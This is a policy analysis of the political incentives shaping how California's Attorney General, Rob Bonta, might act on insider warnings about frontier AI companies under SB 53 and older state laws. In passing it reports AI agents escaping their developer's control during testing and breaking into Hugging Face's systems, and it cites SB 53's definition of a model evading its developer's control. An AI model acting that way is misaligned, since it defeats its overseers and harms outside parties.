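# Political incentives of California's elected Attorney General in dealing with frontier AI companies

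## What can the Attorney General do with an insider's warning?

California's Attorney General is the state's chief law officer, who heads its Department of Justice, represents it in court, and enforces its consumer, charity and environmental laws against private companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state, so the office has unusually direct legal reach over frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since January 2026, a state law has also named the office as a place where those companies' employees can take a warning that their employer is doing something dangerous. Whether anything comes of the warning is mostly up to the Attorney General, an elected politician who serves a four-year term and can serve at most two.

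Rob Bonta, a Democrat, has held the office since 2021, when Governor Gavin Newsom appointed him. He won a full term in 2022 and another on 3 November 2026. Bonta does not need the governor's signature to open an investigation or file a suit. Voters elect the two officials separately, and Justia's index of the state's Government Code lists the Attorney General as a constitutional officer, in a separate chapter from the governor. CalMatters' voter guide *Attorney General* (2026) loosely describes the job as carrying out the governor's law enforcement directives.

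Much of the office's power over technology companies comes from laws that predate modern AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry, so the state can use it against a company that broke another statute or told customers its product was safer than it was. Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public, whether or not customers are affected, and a court can order whoever is responsible to stop.

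The office also supervises charities. A charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose, and the Attorney General can investigate and sue them when they do not. This power gives the office a hold on OpenAI, which has a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation at its head, but not on Google or Meta, which have no charity in that position. It is why OpenAI needed Bonta's acceptance when it changed its corporate form in October 2025. Outside groups still want the office to use this power. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that in May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and to compel documents about alleged conflicts of interest.

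### Who may report, and about what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the law that deals with frontier AI companies by name. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and publish a report with each new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The bill sets no particular safety standard, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) points out, so a company mostly writes its own rules and is then answerable for following them.

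SB 53 gives its widest whistleblower protection to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees may report a danger to the Attorney General even if nobody has broken a law. An older statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects other employees only if they report a violation of the law, which can include a violation of SB 53. It is unclear exactly who counts as "covered". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the team that handles catastrophic risk. Neither law protects contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

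"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this excludes a risk of 49 deaths, and a cyberattack of any size if a human directs the model to commit it. An employee who fears a danger outside the definition has to find a legal violation in it, such as a false public statement about safety or, at OpenAI, a breach of the foundation's charitable duties.

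Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* raises doubt about whether "the attorney general" in the act means California's or the federal one. The enacted text seems to mean California's, because it lists "a federal authority" as a separate recipient of warnings and lets covered employees use the hotline that California's Attorney General runs.

Under the enacted text, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The state can recover that penalty in an action "brought only by the Attorney General", so district attorneys, rival companies and members of the public cannot collect it. The employee can sue separately over retaliation, as the National Law Review explains, but that suit covers the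 employee's treatment and does not address the underlying danger.

SB 53 does not penalise a company for creating a catastrophic risk. A covered employee may lawfully report a grave danger that the company has honestly disclosed and handled as its framework promised, but the Attorney General would then have nothing to penalise under the act. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the office has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation. The older laws partly fill that gap, since a nuisance claim depends on danger to the public and does not require a broken promise.

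### From the hotline to the courtroom

Suppose a safety engineer calls the hotline and alleges that the company has switched off its monitoring of models under test, though it promised that monitoring in its published framework. The Attorney General could respond in several ways, each more expensive and more visible than the last.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the Attorney General's duties under section 1102.7 of the Labor Code. The Attorney General must run a whistleblower hotline, refer calls to the appropriate government authority for "review and possible investigation", and keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review. It is less clear which authority would be appropriate for a warning about AI. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the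 Institute for Law & AI finds no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks. The sensible choice may be the Attorney General's own lawyers, who are free to decide how to respond.

SB 53 adds little to that duty. The act says the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review developers' incident reports, but it doesn't require the Attorney General to do anything with employees' reports except produce an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The Attorney General "may" pass a report on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets, security and public safety. A large company must give an employee who uses its internal channel monthly updates on what it has done. The act doesn't require the Attorney General to give any updates, so the engineer could wait indefinitely without hearing anything.

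Reading a warning takes a lawyer some hours, and longer if the office has to find someone who can judge the technical claim. Almost nobody outside the office learns of it. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot get them by request. The exemption protects the engineer, but it also hides from voters whether the office did anything. Section 1102.7 makes information received through the hotline confidential, but only through the initial review, and its wording does not cover reports made another way. The Institute for Law & AI therefore goes a little too far, as regards hotline calls, when it criticises the external channels for lacking any requirement of anonymity or confidentiality.

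The office can next question the company informally. It can call the company's general counsel without going to court or announcing anything. In September 2025, Bonta said that he had recently spoken with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about chatbots and harm to children, and that he was "encouraged", according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Such a conversation takes the office little effort, but the company may refuse to answer or answer selectively, and the public learns of the conversation only if one side mentions it.

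This may be the most dangerous moment for the engineer. The company now knows that the state is interested in monitoring in one test environment, and perhaps a dozen people could have tipped off the state. Retaliation is illegal, but the Institute for Law & AI puts the state fine for it at no more than $10,000 per violation. A lawsuit by the engineer is a stronger deterrent, because once the engineer shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway.

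If informal questions fail, the office can issue an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, before filing any lawsuit. The power comes from a general statute on state departments. Under *Government Code section 11180* (Public.Law), a department head "may" investigate and sue over matters within the department's jurisdiction. *Government Code section 11181* (Public.Law) allows the department head to issue subpoenas, send written questions, inspect records and take testimony under oath. In a case involving the company Rocklite (SCOCAL), the California Supreme Court held that a court can enforce a department head's subpoena even when no formal hearing is pending.

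A company that receives a subpoena learns for certain that it is under investigation, because Public.Law's *Government Code section 11184* requires the office to serve it in the same manner as a court summons. The office can choose whether to tell the public. Under Bonta, the California Attorney General's Office did so a day after serving OpenAI, in its press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Nothing in these sections required that release. It put pressure on the company and showed voters an Attorney General at work, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much each purpose mattered.

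The work increases sharply at this point, since lawyers must draft the demands, argue over their scope and read the responses, which may contain little useful information. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office's November 2026 filing against OpenAI, alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, though this is only the state's account. If a company refuses to comply, the office "may" petition the superior court under Public.Law's *Government Code section 11187*, and a company that defies the resulting order risks contempt. The petition is again optional, so the office can also let the matter rest. It can also share its evidence with other prosecutors and agencies that agree to keep it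 confidential, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*.

The Attorney General's office and the company can negotiate at any point. The company might restore the monitoring, accept an outside auditor or promise regular reports, and in return the office would hold off on suing. No law requires the Attorney General to negotiate or to accept a good offer. An agreement is far cheaper than a trial and can change a company's conduct within weeks, which matters if the danger is real and near. But the facts may never come out, because a private agreement involves no judge unless the parties ask a court to enter it as a judgment, and the public learns only what the parties publish.

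The last choice is to sue. A lawsuit is public, so competitors, investors and the engineer's colleagues will learn of it. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), for example, is a press release publicizing the OpenAI suit. Litigation against a rich defendant can run for years, and the state has to staff it throughout. The OpenAI complaint lists eight government lawyers besides Bonta. A loss would be just as public as the filing, and it could set a precedent that shields the whole industry.

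### What a violation costs

Penalties under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, at $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. The current Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation (Counsel Stack, *California § 17206*), and the state's false-advertising law allows a separate penalty of the same size (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17536*).

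| Law | Who can seek the penalty | Maximum per violation | Violations needed to reach $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Attorney General only | $1,000,000 | 1 |
| Unfair Competition Law | Attorney General, district attorneys, some city attorneys and county counsel | $2,500 | 400 |
| False-advertising law | Attorney General, district attorneys, county counsel, city attorneys | $2,500 | 400 |
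| Labor Code fine for retaliation | Labor Commissioner | $10,000 | 100 |

The older Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum total depends on what a court counts as a violation. The complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If it instead counted each customer who received a misleading promise about safety, 400 customers would bring the maximum to $1 million, which matches SB 53's cap for a single violation, and 400,000 customers would bring it to $1 billion. Consumer AI products have hundreds of millions of users. A court would not award anything close to $2,500 for each of them, but an Attorney General who can tie an insider's evidence to a statement that many customers saw has far more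 bargaining power than SB 53 alone provides.

Money may also be the smaller part of a case. The caption of the OpenAI complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but not SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them. Neither demand is subject to SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation.

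Local prosecutors can also enforce the older laws. A district attorney who reasonably believes that a company has violated the Unfair Competition Law can use the same investigative powers as the Attorney General, according to a legal opinion by the California Attorney General's Office. San Francisco's city attorney can also sue under that law, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in the city. SB 53's text doesn't settle whether a local prosecutor could avoid its exclusive penalty clause by presenting a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice in such a suit. A more immediate obstacle is that local prosecutors may not see the warning, because SB 53 doesn't list them among the officials to whom the Attorney General may forward an employee's report. The engineer could write to a local prosecutor directly and would be protected when reporting a violation of law. However, a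 covered employee who has evidence of danger but not of a violation is protected outside the company only when reporting to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

There are good reasons to give a law officer this much freedom. Some warnings are mistaken, a few are malicious, and lawyers who spend two years on one AI company cannot spend that time pursuing fraudulent landlords or polluters. A decision to leave a report alone may therefore have nothing to do with politics, but outsiders cannot easily check. The report is secret, and SB 53 neither gives the caller a right to an answer nor sets a deadline. Almost any Attorney General would probably make the same decision when the evidence is overwhelming or plainly worthless. But warnings about frontier AI will often fall in between, because they are technically difficult, expensive to prove, and about a harm that has not happened yet.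 In those cases, the Attorney General's own reasons for wanting or avoiding a fight are most likely to affect the decision.

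## Does ambition make attorneys general more aggressive?

People who follow state politics often assume that an attorney general who wants to become governor will sue big companies to get noticed. Ambition could also discourage such lawsuits, because a future candidate needs donors, endorsements and some goodwill from business. A more charitable view is that elections make the office answerable to the public, so an ambitious attorney general sues when voters want a lawsuit and otherwise works on something else. Political scientists have found some evidence for each view. Nearly all of it comes from consumer fraud, antitrust, securities and ordinary crime, so it only partly applies to how an attorney general would respond to a warning from inside an AI company.

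### How many attorneys general seek higher office

*Lure of Direct Impact Draws Members of Congress into Attorney General Roles*, an article by the attorneys general's national association (NAAG), repeats an old joke that "AG" stands for "aspiring governor". Klein's 2025 law review article, *Does Method Matter?*, traces the careers of 424 attorneys general who served in the fifty states between 1970 and 2020, excluding incumbents who had not yet run for anything else. Of those who first won the office in an election, 62.4 per cent later sought high political office, compared with 17.0 per cent of those who were first appointed. Almost half of the elected group (131 of 271) ran for governor, and 41 of them won.

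California's attorneys general were more likely than most to run for another office. Seven of the nine in Klein's data (78 per cent) did so, and the data end before Xavier Becerra ran for governor.

Candidacies are an imperfect measure of ambition. They miss attorneys general who wanted to be governor but stayed out because they polled badly, and they include some who entered an open race without having planned to. Elections may also attract ambitious people more than they create ambition. Rates vary widely by state, from no more than a quarter of elected attorneys general running for another office in Colorado, Indiana and Wisconsin to 55 per cent in Maine, where the legislature picks the attorney general. Klein tracked careers and not lawsuits, so the figures don't show whether any of these people behaved differently in office.

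The job was once the capstone of a career, according to Regulatory Oversight's *The Evolution of State Attorneys General* (2023), but has since become more of a step in one. Associated Press' *They're a path to becoming governor* (2024) describes it as a destination too, and NAAG notes that members of Congress have recently chosen to run for it. Becerra left Congress for the job in 2017. It can be impossible to tell from outside whether an attorney general sues companies to build a campaign or because they enjoy the work.

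### Who joins the big cases

Much of the research on attorneys general uses multistate consumer cases, in which many states pursue one company together. These cases suit researchers because many attorneys general get the same opportunity at about the same time, and some take it while others don't. Modern multistate cases began with a settlement with General Motors in the late 1970s, according to NAAG's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions*. Colin Provost, a political scientist at University College London, has studied them most closely. *The Politics of Consumer Protection* (Provost 2006) describes a process in which one state or a small group does most of the early investigation. Other states then file their own suits, help with the remaining work and share the money, and the company usually settles quickly without admitting guilt.

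Provost compared how often each state took part in such settlements between 1989 and 1998. States with more liberal voters were more active, and a state's social and economic make-up also helped explain the differences. Provost's earlier article, *State Attorneys General, Entrepreneurship, and Consumer Protection in the New Federalism* (2003), used a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no choice, to analyze decisions to join seven high-profile cases from 1996 to 1998. Voters' ideology again had one of the strongest effects, along with how the state sets up the attorney general's office.

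This supports the view that elections make the office answerable, but liberal states may simply elect liberal lawyers who would have sued anyway. In that case, voters would choose the attorney general's opinions on election day and exert little pressure afterwards, so an insider should care more about what the attorney general believes than about the latest poll. A state's participation rate can't separate these explanations. It also counts an office that led an investigation for two years the same as one that signed on in the last month.

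Provost (2010), in *An Integrated Model of U.S. State Attorney General Behavior in Multi-State Litigation*, examined whether each state joined each of 172 suits that states filed and settled between 1989 and 2002. Attorneys general were more likely to join when consumer interests were strong, when the company's conduct was severe and when the case promised a bigger settlement. Provost expected them to favor bigger settlements "whether it is for public interest or electoral goals", since money for the state's consumers serves both, so this finding doesn't separate ambition from public service. The data also leave out cases that attorneys general considered but dropped before filing, so they miss any caution that kept a suit from being filed.

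The prospect of money can outweigh an attorney general's ideology. *Antitrust Law and Distributive Politics in the American States* (Provost, 2014) found that attorneys general generally followed their voters' leanings in antitrust cases, but those from conservative states were more willing to set their principles aside when the defendant was large and wealthy and a reward was likely.

None of these studies measures ambition directly. Provost's *When is AG Short for Aspiring Governor?* (2010) comes closest. It found that attorneys general who were active in multistate litigation were also likely to run for higher office, as journalists had claimed for years. But the analysis uses litigation to predict candidacy, while the popular claim is that ambition leads to litigation. Some attorneys general might have sued for publicity because they already planned to run. Others might have sued because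 the cases were good, and decided to run only after the cases made them well known. Energetic people may also just do more of everything. Provost did find that attorneys general differ in ambition from the start of their service, which is consistent with the popular claim but doesn't establish it.

### Elected and appointed enforcers

Comparing elected officials with unelected ones better shows the effect of elections. The largest gap is in securities law. For a 2013 study discussed in the National Law Review, Amanda Rose and Larry LeBlanc reviewed 5,441 annual reports in which 1,977 listed companies disclosed their important litigation. States with elected securities enforcers brought securities matters at more than four times the rate of other states, after controls for other differences. The rate was nearly seven times as high where the enforcer was an elected Democrat.

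Only about a third of states elected their securities enforcer, and the reports covered 2004 to 2006, during New York attorney general Eliot Spitzer's famous campaign against Wall Street. His office alone could account for much of the gap. People also disagree about whether a high rate is good. A former securities commissioner, writing in the National Law Review, took the numbers as support for appointing enforcers, who do not have to raise campaign money, but they could equally mean that appointed enforcers do too little.

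Byers and Shay (2025), in *The electoral connection, state attorneys general, and the dynamics of incarceration rates*, compared incarceration rates in all fifty states from 2001 to 2017. As violent crime goes from the lowest level in the data to the highest, the predicted rate rises from 293 to 477 prisoners per 100,000 residents in states with an elected attorney general, and from 263 to 333 in states with an appointed one. The difference between elected and appointed offices is statistically significant only when crime is about one standard deviation above average, so elections seem to matter when the public is already alarmed.

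No state changed how it picks its attorney general in those years, and only about 14 per cent of the observations come from states that appoint one. Those few states could differ from the rest in ways the model does not account for. Attorneys general also have limited direct control over prison numbers, which depend heavily on judges, local prosecutors and legislators. Still, the pattern held for elected Democrats as well as Republicans, though less strongly. This suggests that pressure from voters is real and can move attorneys general away from their party's usual preferences.

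Byers and Shay argue that elections motivate an attorney general even if voters don't follow the office closely, because an elected official worries that a skilled challenger will notice a problem and campaign on it. A challenger can do that with crime rates, which are public, but not with a hotline call that nobody has heard of. Bonta cannot run for a third term, so he would only face such a challenger in a race for another office.

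### Reasons to be careful with powerful companies

Caution is harder to study than aggression, because cases that are never brought leave few records. Some of the best evidence comes from federal prosecutors, who are not elected. In *From Prosecutor to Partner*, Miller and Curry (2026) found that prosecutors who left for private practice had treated corporate defendants more leniently than those who stayed in government, most clearly when a big law firm was involved in the case. They reason that a prosecutor who hopes to join such a firm may gain more from a reputation for being reasonable than from one for being zealous.

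The federal judge Jed Rakoff has argued the opposite about individual defendants. He thinks convicting a prominent executive can make a prosecutor's career, and that this more than offsets the pull of a future job. Both could be true because, as Miller and Curry note, the same prosecutor may be hard on executives and soft on their company.

Some attorneys general also join law firms after leaving office. Provost began studying them in *The Complexity of Revolving Doors in Regulation*, and the completed study covers 194 attorneys general who served between 1991 and 2020. Those who had run for higher office and lost were more likely to join a large firm. The share of multistate suits they had initiated made no clear difference, although the number of lawyers in a state complicated that result. An ambitious attorney general may therefore be considering a law firm job as well as higher office,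 and some of the firms that would hire a defeated candidate defend companies against the states. But this does not show that any attorney general went easy on a company to get a job. Most of the sixteen current and former officials Provost interviewed thought it unusual for a former attorney general to ask the office to drop an investigation. Campaign donations might also buy some leniency. *The Firm-Level Effects of Political Connections to State Attorneys General* (Wiedemann 2022) found signs of this in close races, though from few cases.

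Publicity can hurt an attorney general in court. James Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine, told the Associated Press that attorneys general who act like members of Congress "won't get the deference from judges" that the office deserves.

California's AI companies are local, unlike many of the defendants in this research. In Rose and LeBlanc's data, 68 per cent of the state matters involved firms from outside the state. A state that sues a distant bank puts few of its own jobs at risk, and its attorney general annoys few local donors. An attorney general's record against out-of-state companies may therefore be weak evidence of how hard the same person would press a large employer at home.

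### More cases, or different ones?

Ambition could lead an office to bring more cases, or only to choose different ones. An office with a fixed number of lawyers may only be able to choose different ones. The evidence that ambition increases the number of cases is fairly weak. Rose and LeBlanc's fourfold gap concerns elections rather than ambition, and many elected officials don't seek higher office. Multistate cases can also inflate the count, because joining one late takes far less work than starting one.

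There is better evidence on which cases attorneys general choose. They favour cases with severe misconduct, large likely settlements and rich defendants, and their voters' ideology affects which ones they join. Their choices also depend on party. Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026) cites a count of 138 cases by state attorneys general against the first Trump administration, or about 35 a year. They filed 78 multistate suits against the Obama administration, or about 10 a year. A rise in ambition surely does not explain the whole increase, because the Trump administration gave Democratic attorneys general a new opponent whom their voters disliked and whom they could sue with little political risk at home.

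Some cases also appeal to attorneys general because they reach beyond the state. Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, argues in the book *Federalism on Trial* that state litigators have used lawsuits against large corporations and the federal government to influence national policy, according to Regulatory Oversight. His argument doesn't isolate personal ambition, since an attorney general may want to change national policy without wanting another job. But it suggests that an AI case could be attractive, because no federal agency is clearly in charge of catastrophic AI risk and a settlement with one company in California could set terms for the whole country. Bonta made the general point in a March 2026 interview quoted by Gibson Dunn: "If the federal government fails to act, [states] can act."

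A frontier AI company is rich, famous and active in every state, which should make it an appealing target for an ambitious attorney general. An insider's warning about such a company is less appealing, because acting on it may require the Attorney General to go first and alone, over a harm that has not happened yet and with no refunds to announce. In Rose and LeBlanc's data, 91 per cent of the state matters came with a related federal action or investigation, and in multistate cases most offices join after someone else has investigated. For these reasons, ambition probably makes a lawsuit more likely after a public incident than before one. Bonta sued OpenAI four months after the company's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

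### California's attorneys general since 1979

The table below covers the seven people who held the office between 1979 and 2021, excluding an acting Attorney General who served for five weeks. The last column is a judgement about the main themes of each campaign.

| Attorney General | In office | Later campaigns | Was a fight with business prominent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Deukmejian (Republican) | 1979–83 | Governor, 1982: won | No, mainly crime |
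| John Van de Kamp (Democrat) | 1983–91 | Governor, 1990: lost the primary | Partly, through an environmental ballot measure that industry opposed |
| Dan Lungren (Republican) | 1991–99 | Governor, 1998: lost | No, mainly crime |
| Bill Lockyer (Democrat) | 1999–2007 | State treasurer, 2006: won | Not very |
| Jerry Brown (Democrat) | 2007–11 | Governor, 2010: won | Not very, mainly experience and the state budget |
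| Kamala Harris (Democrat) | 2011–17 | US Senate, 2016: won; vice president, 2020: won; president, 2024: lost | Yes, a settlement with mortgage banks |
| Xavier Becerra (Democrat) | 2017–21 | Governor, 2026: won | No, mainly experience |

All seven ran for another office, and five won the first one they tried for. Lockyer's move to treasurer was more a lateral move than a promotion. Brown had been governor for eight years before becoming Attorney General, so his 2010 victory in the governor's race owed a lot to his earlier career.

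Harris is the clearest example of a politician who gained from fighting companies. In 2011 she pulled California out of settlement talks between the states and the five largest mortgage banks, and in 2012 she accepted a deal that gave the state's homeowners much more relief. The case had nearly everything that attracts attorneys general in Provost's research: severe misconduct, rich defendants, a huge settlement and many voters who had lost or feared losing their homes. Four of the five banks were also based in other states.

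Becerra won the governorship in a very different way. *It's official* (Kuang 2026) describes the governor-elect as "mild-mannered" and "risk-averse", and reports that eight months before the election he was polling so badly that he faced pressure to drop out. In April the leading Democrat left the race over sexual assault allegations, and party insiders and interest groups rallied behind Becerra, who stressed his long experience in government and avoided sweeping promises. His win does not look like a reward for suing companies. Caution may have helped him, because a candidate with few enemies is well placed when a front-runner drops out. But Becerra had left the Attorney General's office five years earlier and had since run the federal health department, so voters had much more than his lawsuits to judge him on.

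An Attorney General does not need a fight with business to win higher office. Deukmejian, Brown and Becerra all became governor without making one central to their campaigns. Harris had such a fight and still reached the Senate. But seven careers are too few to show whether a fight helps. Even if the seven were a random sample, their five wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 29 to 96 per cent. All seven also ran for higher office, so there is no unambitious Attorney General among them for comparison. A better test would compare the cases each of them brought with those each turned down, but there is no public list of the cases they turned down.

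## What do California voters reward?

Rob Bonta faced little risk of losing the 2026 general election. In the early December count, he had 65.5 per cent of the vote (about 8.6 million votes) to 34.5 per cent (4.5 million) for his Republican opponent, Michael Gates. His share was up from 63.6 per cent on election night, as reported in the Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026). The figures may still change slightly before the results are certified, which is due by 11 December, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Results*.

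In October, Law360's *'Foregone' Outcome In Calif. AG Election Has National Impact* reported that lawyers and scholars largely expected Bonta to win. Gates raised about $672,000 in the first quarter to Bonta's $450,000, the Star-Telegram reported, and argued that an incumbent from the ruling party should be doing better in the polls. But in the June primary, where candidates of every party share one ballot and the top two go on to November, Bonta won 56.6 per cent of the vote and Gates 37.9.

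The table below suggests that Bonta's large win mostly reflects support for his party rather than approval of how he has used the office. It compares each Democratic candidate for Attorney General with the Democrat who ran for governor on the same day. The results before 2026 come from Ballotpedia's *California Attorney General election, 2026*.

| Year | Attorney General | Share of vote | Governor | Share of vote |
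|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Kamala Harris | 57.5% | Jerry Brown | 60.0% |
| 2018 | Xavier Becerra | 63.6% | Gavin Newsom | 61.9% |
| 2022 | Rob Bonta | 59.1% | Gavin Newsom | 59.2% |
| 2026 | Rob Bonta | 65.5% | Xavier Becerra | 65.7% |

Both times Bonta ran, his vote share was within 0.2 points of the Democratic candidate for governor's. His share rose by 6.4 points between 2022 and 2026, a period in which he filed more than 50 lawsuits against the Trump administration. The Democratic share for governor rose by 6.5 points, with a different candidate. Shirley Weber, the Democratic secretary of state, did slightly better than both, with 66.6 per cent, though her job is to run elections and doesn't involve suing companies.

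If many voters had rewarded or punished Bonta for particular cases, his vote share should have differed from the others, though the effects of popular and unpopular cases may have cancelled out. Some Californians do split their tickets, since Harris ran 2.5 points behind Brown in 2014. A serious scandal could still hurt an incumbent. But an ordinary enforcement decision, even a big one, seems unlikely to move enough votes to change the result when the margin is 31 points.

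### After the second term

The state constitution limits Bonta to two terms, so he has to leave office in January 2031, at the end of his second elected term. The 20 months or so he served by appointment don't count towards the limit because they were less than half of a term.

Bonta has so far passed up runs for two other offices, US senator and governor. People mentioned him as a possible Senate candidate after Dianne Feinstein announced her retirement in 2023, but he did not run. In February 2025 he ruled out running for governor and backed Kamala Harris, who had not yet said whether she would run, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rob Bonta pulls name from governor's race, backs Harris to replace Newsom*. By December he was considering a run again, as the lawyer Ettinger (2025) noted on his firm's blog. He ruled it out again on 11 January 2026. KQED's *Attorney General Rob Bonta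 Announces He Won't Run for Governor* reported that polls from late 2025 showed the race wide open.

Bonta said he was seeking re-election because the state needed a "battle-tested" lawyer to fight the Trump administration. That may well be sincere, but a cautious politician choosing between near-certain re-election and a crowded race he might lose would say the same thing. All seven of his elected or appointed predecessors since 1979 ran for another office, which Bonta so far has not done.

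Becerra can seek a second term as governor in 2030, so Bonta might have to challenge a sitting governor of his own party or wait until 2034, more than three years after leaving office. California's Senate seats come up in 2028 and 2030, and Democrats hold both. In his January statement, Bonta talked only about another term as Attorney General. Any reward in a later election for taking on an AI company therefore depends on a race he may never enter, and it is years away unless he runs for the Senate in 2028, which he would have to start preparing for in 2027.

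### What Californians think about AI

Californians are worried about AI, at least where it affects their work and neighborhoods. Emerson College polled 1,000 likely California voters on 13 and 14 February 2026, with a margin of error of 3 points, according to the Dallas Express. Of those polled, 63 per cent expected advances in AI to decrease the number of jobs in their industry, 7.9 per cent expected an increase and 29 per cent expected no impact. Also, 47 per cent opposed data centers in or near their communities, while 24 per cent were in favor.

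Some of this worry may be fairly new. In an older survey by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), just over half of Californians had a negative view of AI, but two-thirds weren't concerned that their employer would cut their jobs or hours because of it, CapRadio reported. People can therefore dislike AI without feeling personally threatened by it. The two surveys can't show a trend, because people can expect their industry to shrink and still feel safe in their own job.

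It is harder to say how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues. Carnegie California (2025), introducing a statewide survey on AI, wrote that the technology had "already moved to the center of policymaking debates", but voters and policymakers don't always care about the same things. *Californians and Their Government* (Baldassare, Bonner and colleagues, 2026), PPIC's May survey, had sections on the elections, the state budget and taxes, and the state of California and the nation, but none on AI.

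PPIC's July survey asked 1,003 likely voters to name the "most important environmental issue facing California today". About 8 per cent chose the environmental impacts of data centers and AI, compared with 17 per cent for water supply and drought. Eight per cent is a respectable share for such a new issue, but the question allows only a rough ranking among environmental issues, not a comparison with crime, housing or the cost of living.

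None of these questions measures trust in AI companies, support for stricter regulation or fear of a catastrophe. Someone can oppose a data center because of its water use without having a view on whether a model might escape its developer's control. An Attorney General could reasonably conclude that suing an AI company won't anger many voters, but not that voters are asking for a lawsuit over safety testing. The job losses that worry voters most are also mostly outside the laws the office would use, because replacing a worker with software is not in itself an unfair business practice or a public nuisance.

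### AI in the race between Bonta and Gates

AI enforcement doesn't seem to have been an issue between the two candidates. Gates was city attorney of Huntington Beach for a decade and then worked in the civil rights division of the US Department of Justice. Stateside (2026), a government-affairs firm, described his platform as public safety, support for law enforcement and local control, including a pledge to challenge state mandates that override cities on housing and land use. His statement in the California Secretary of State's *Attorney General Candidate Statements* covers violent crime first and then fentanyl. In KQED's voter guide, he promised to prosecute "fraud and corruption in Sacramento", protect parents' rights, keep boys out of girls' sports and support voter ID.

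Gates thus complained mainly about government, and his call for local control was about what cities may do, so his campaign gave voters no good way to tell how he would have treated OpenAI or Google. A Republican who dislikes state mandates might have been slower to enforce SB 53, but he might also have been eager to sue a large San Francisco technology company.

Bonta didn't file a candidate statement. In his campaign's announcement, *Attorney General Rob Bonta Reaffirms His Commitment to Defending California* (2026), he promised to keep fighting "corporate greed and vicious attacks from Washington". Its list of achievements covers lawsuits against the federal government, $168 billion in federal funding, retail theft, fentanyl, housing and greedy landlords. The list doesn't mention AI or name any technology company. Stateside also noted his aggressive approach to consumer protection, which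 is the closest these campaign materials come to AI.

While in office, Bonta did take a position on AI. In December 2025 he joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing a possible move by the Federal Communications Commission to override state AI laws (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). But this was an easy position for a California Democrat, because it meant opposing the Trump administration alongside many other states. Pressing a large local employer over its safety practices would have been harder to campaign on.

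Both candidates could have campaigned on AI after the Hugging Face incident in July. The Daily Bruin's election-night account instead describes one campaigning on Trump and the other on local government, spending and police funding. The only candidate whose priorities in KQED's guide included the technology industry was Marjorie Mikels of the Green Party, who wanted to "Restrict Big Tech's Take-over of Media and our Lives". She got 5.4 per cent in the primary, which probably reflects her party more than her views on technology. Bonta's win therefore gives him no particular mandate on AI, but it doesn't suggest that voters would object if he acted.

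### Does a safe seat encourage risk?

People disagree about how a safe seat affects an Attorney General. It might free them to take on powerful opponents, because voters won't punish a failure, or make them lazy or timid, because voters won't reward a success.

Bonta's use of publicity is some evidence against the second idea, because he has sought it without facing a close election. In a column for CalMatters, Dan Walters (2024) called his re-election "a political cakewalk" and argued that he wouldn't need so much publicity unless he was preparing to run for governor. Bonta then stayed out of the governor's race, but the publicity continued. In August 2026, Walters was still complaining about it in *Attorney General Rob Bonta Excels at Self-Promotion But Buries Legal Losses*. Bonta may be building a reputation for a later race, may think that publicity helps his cases, or may just like it.

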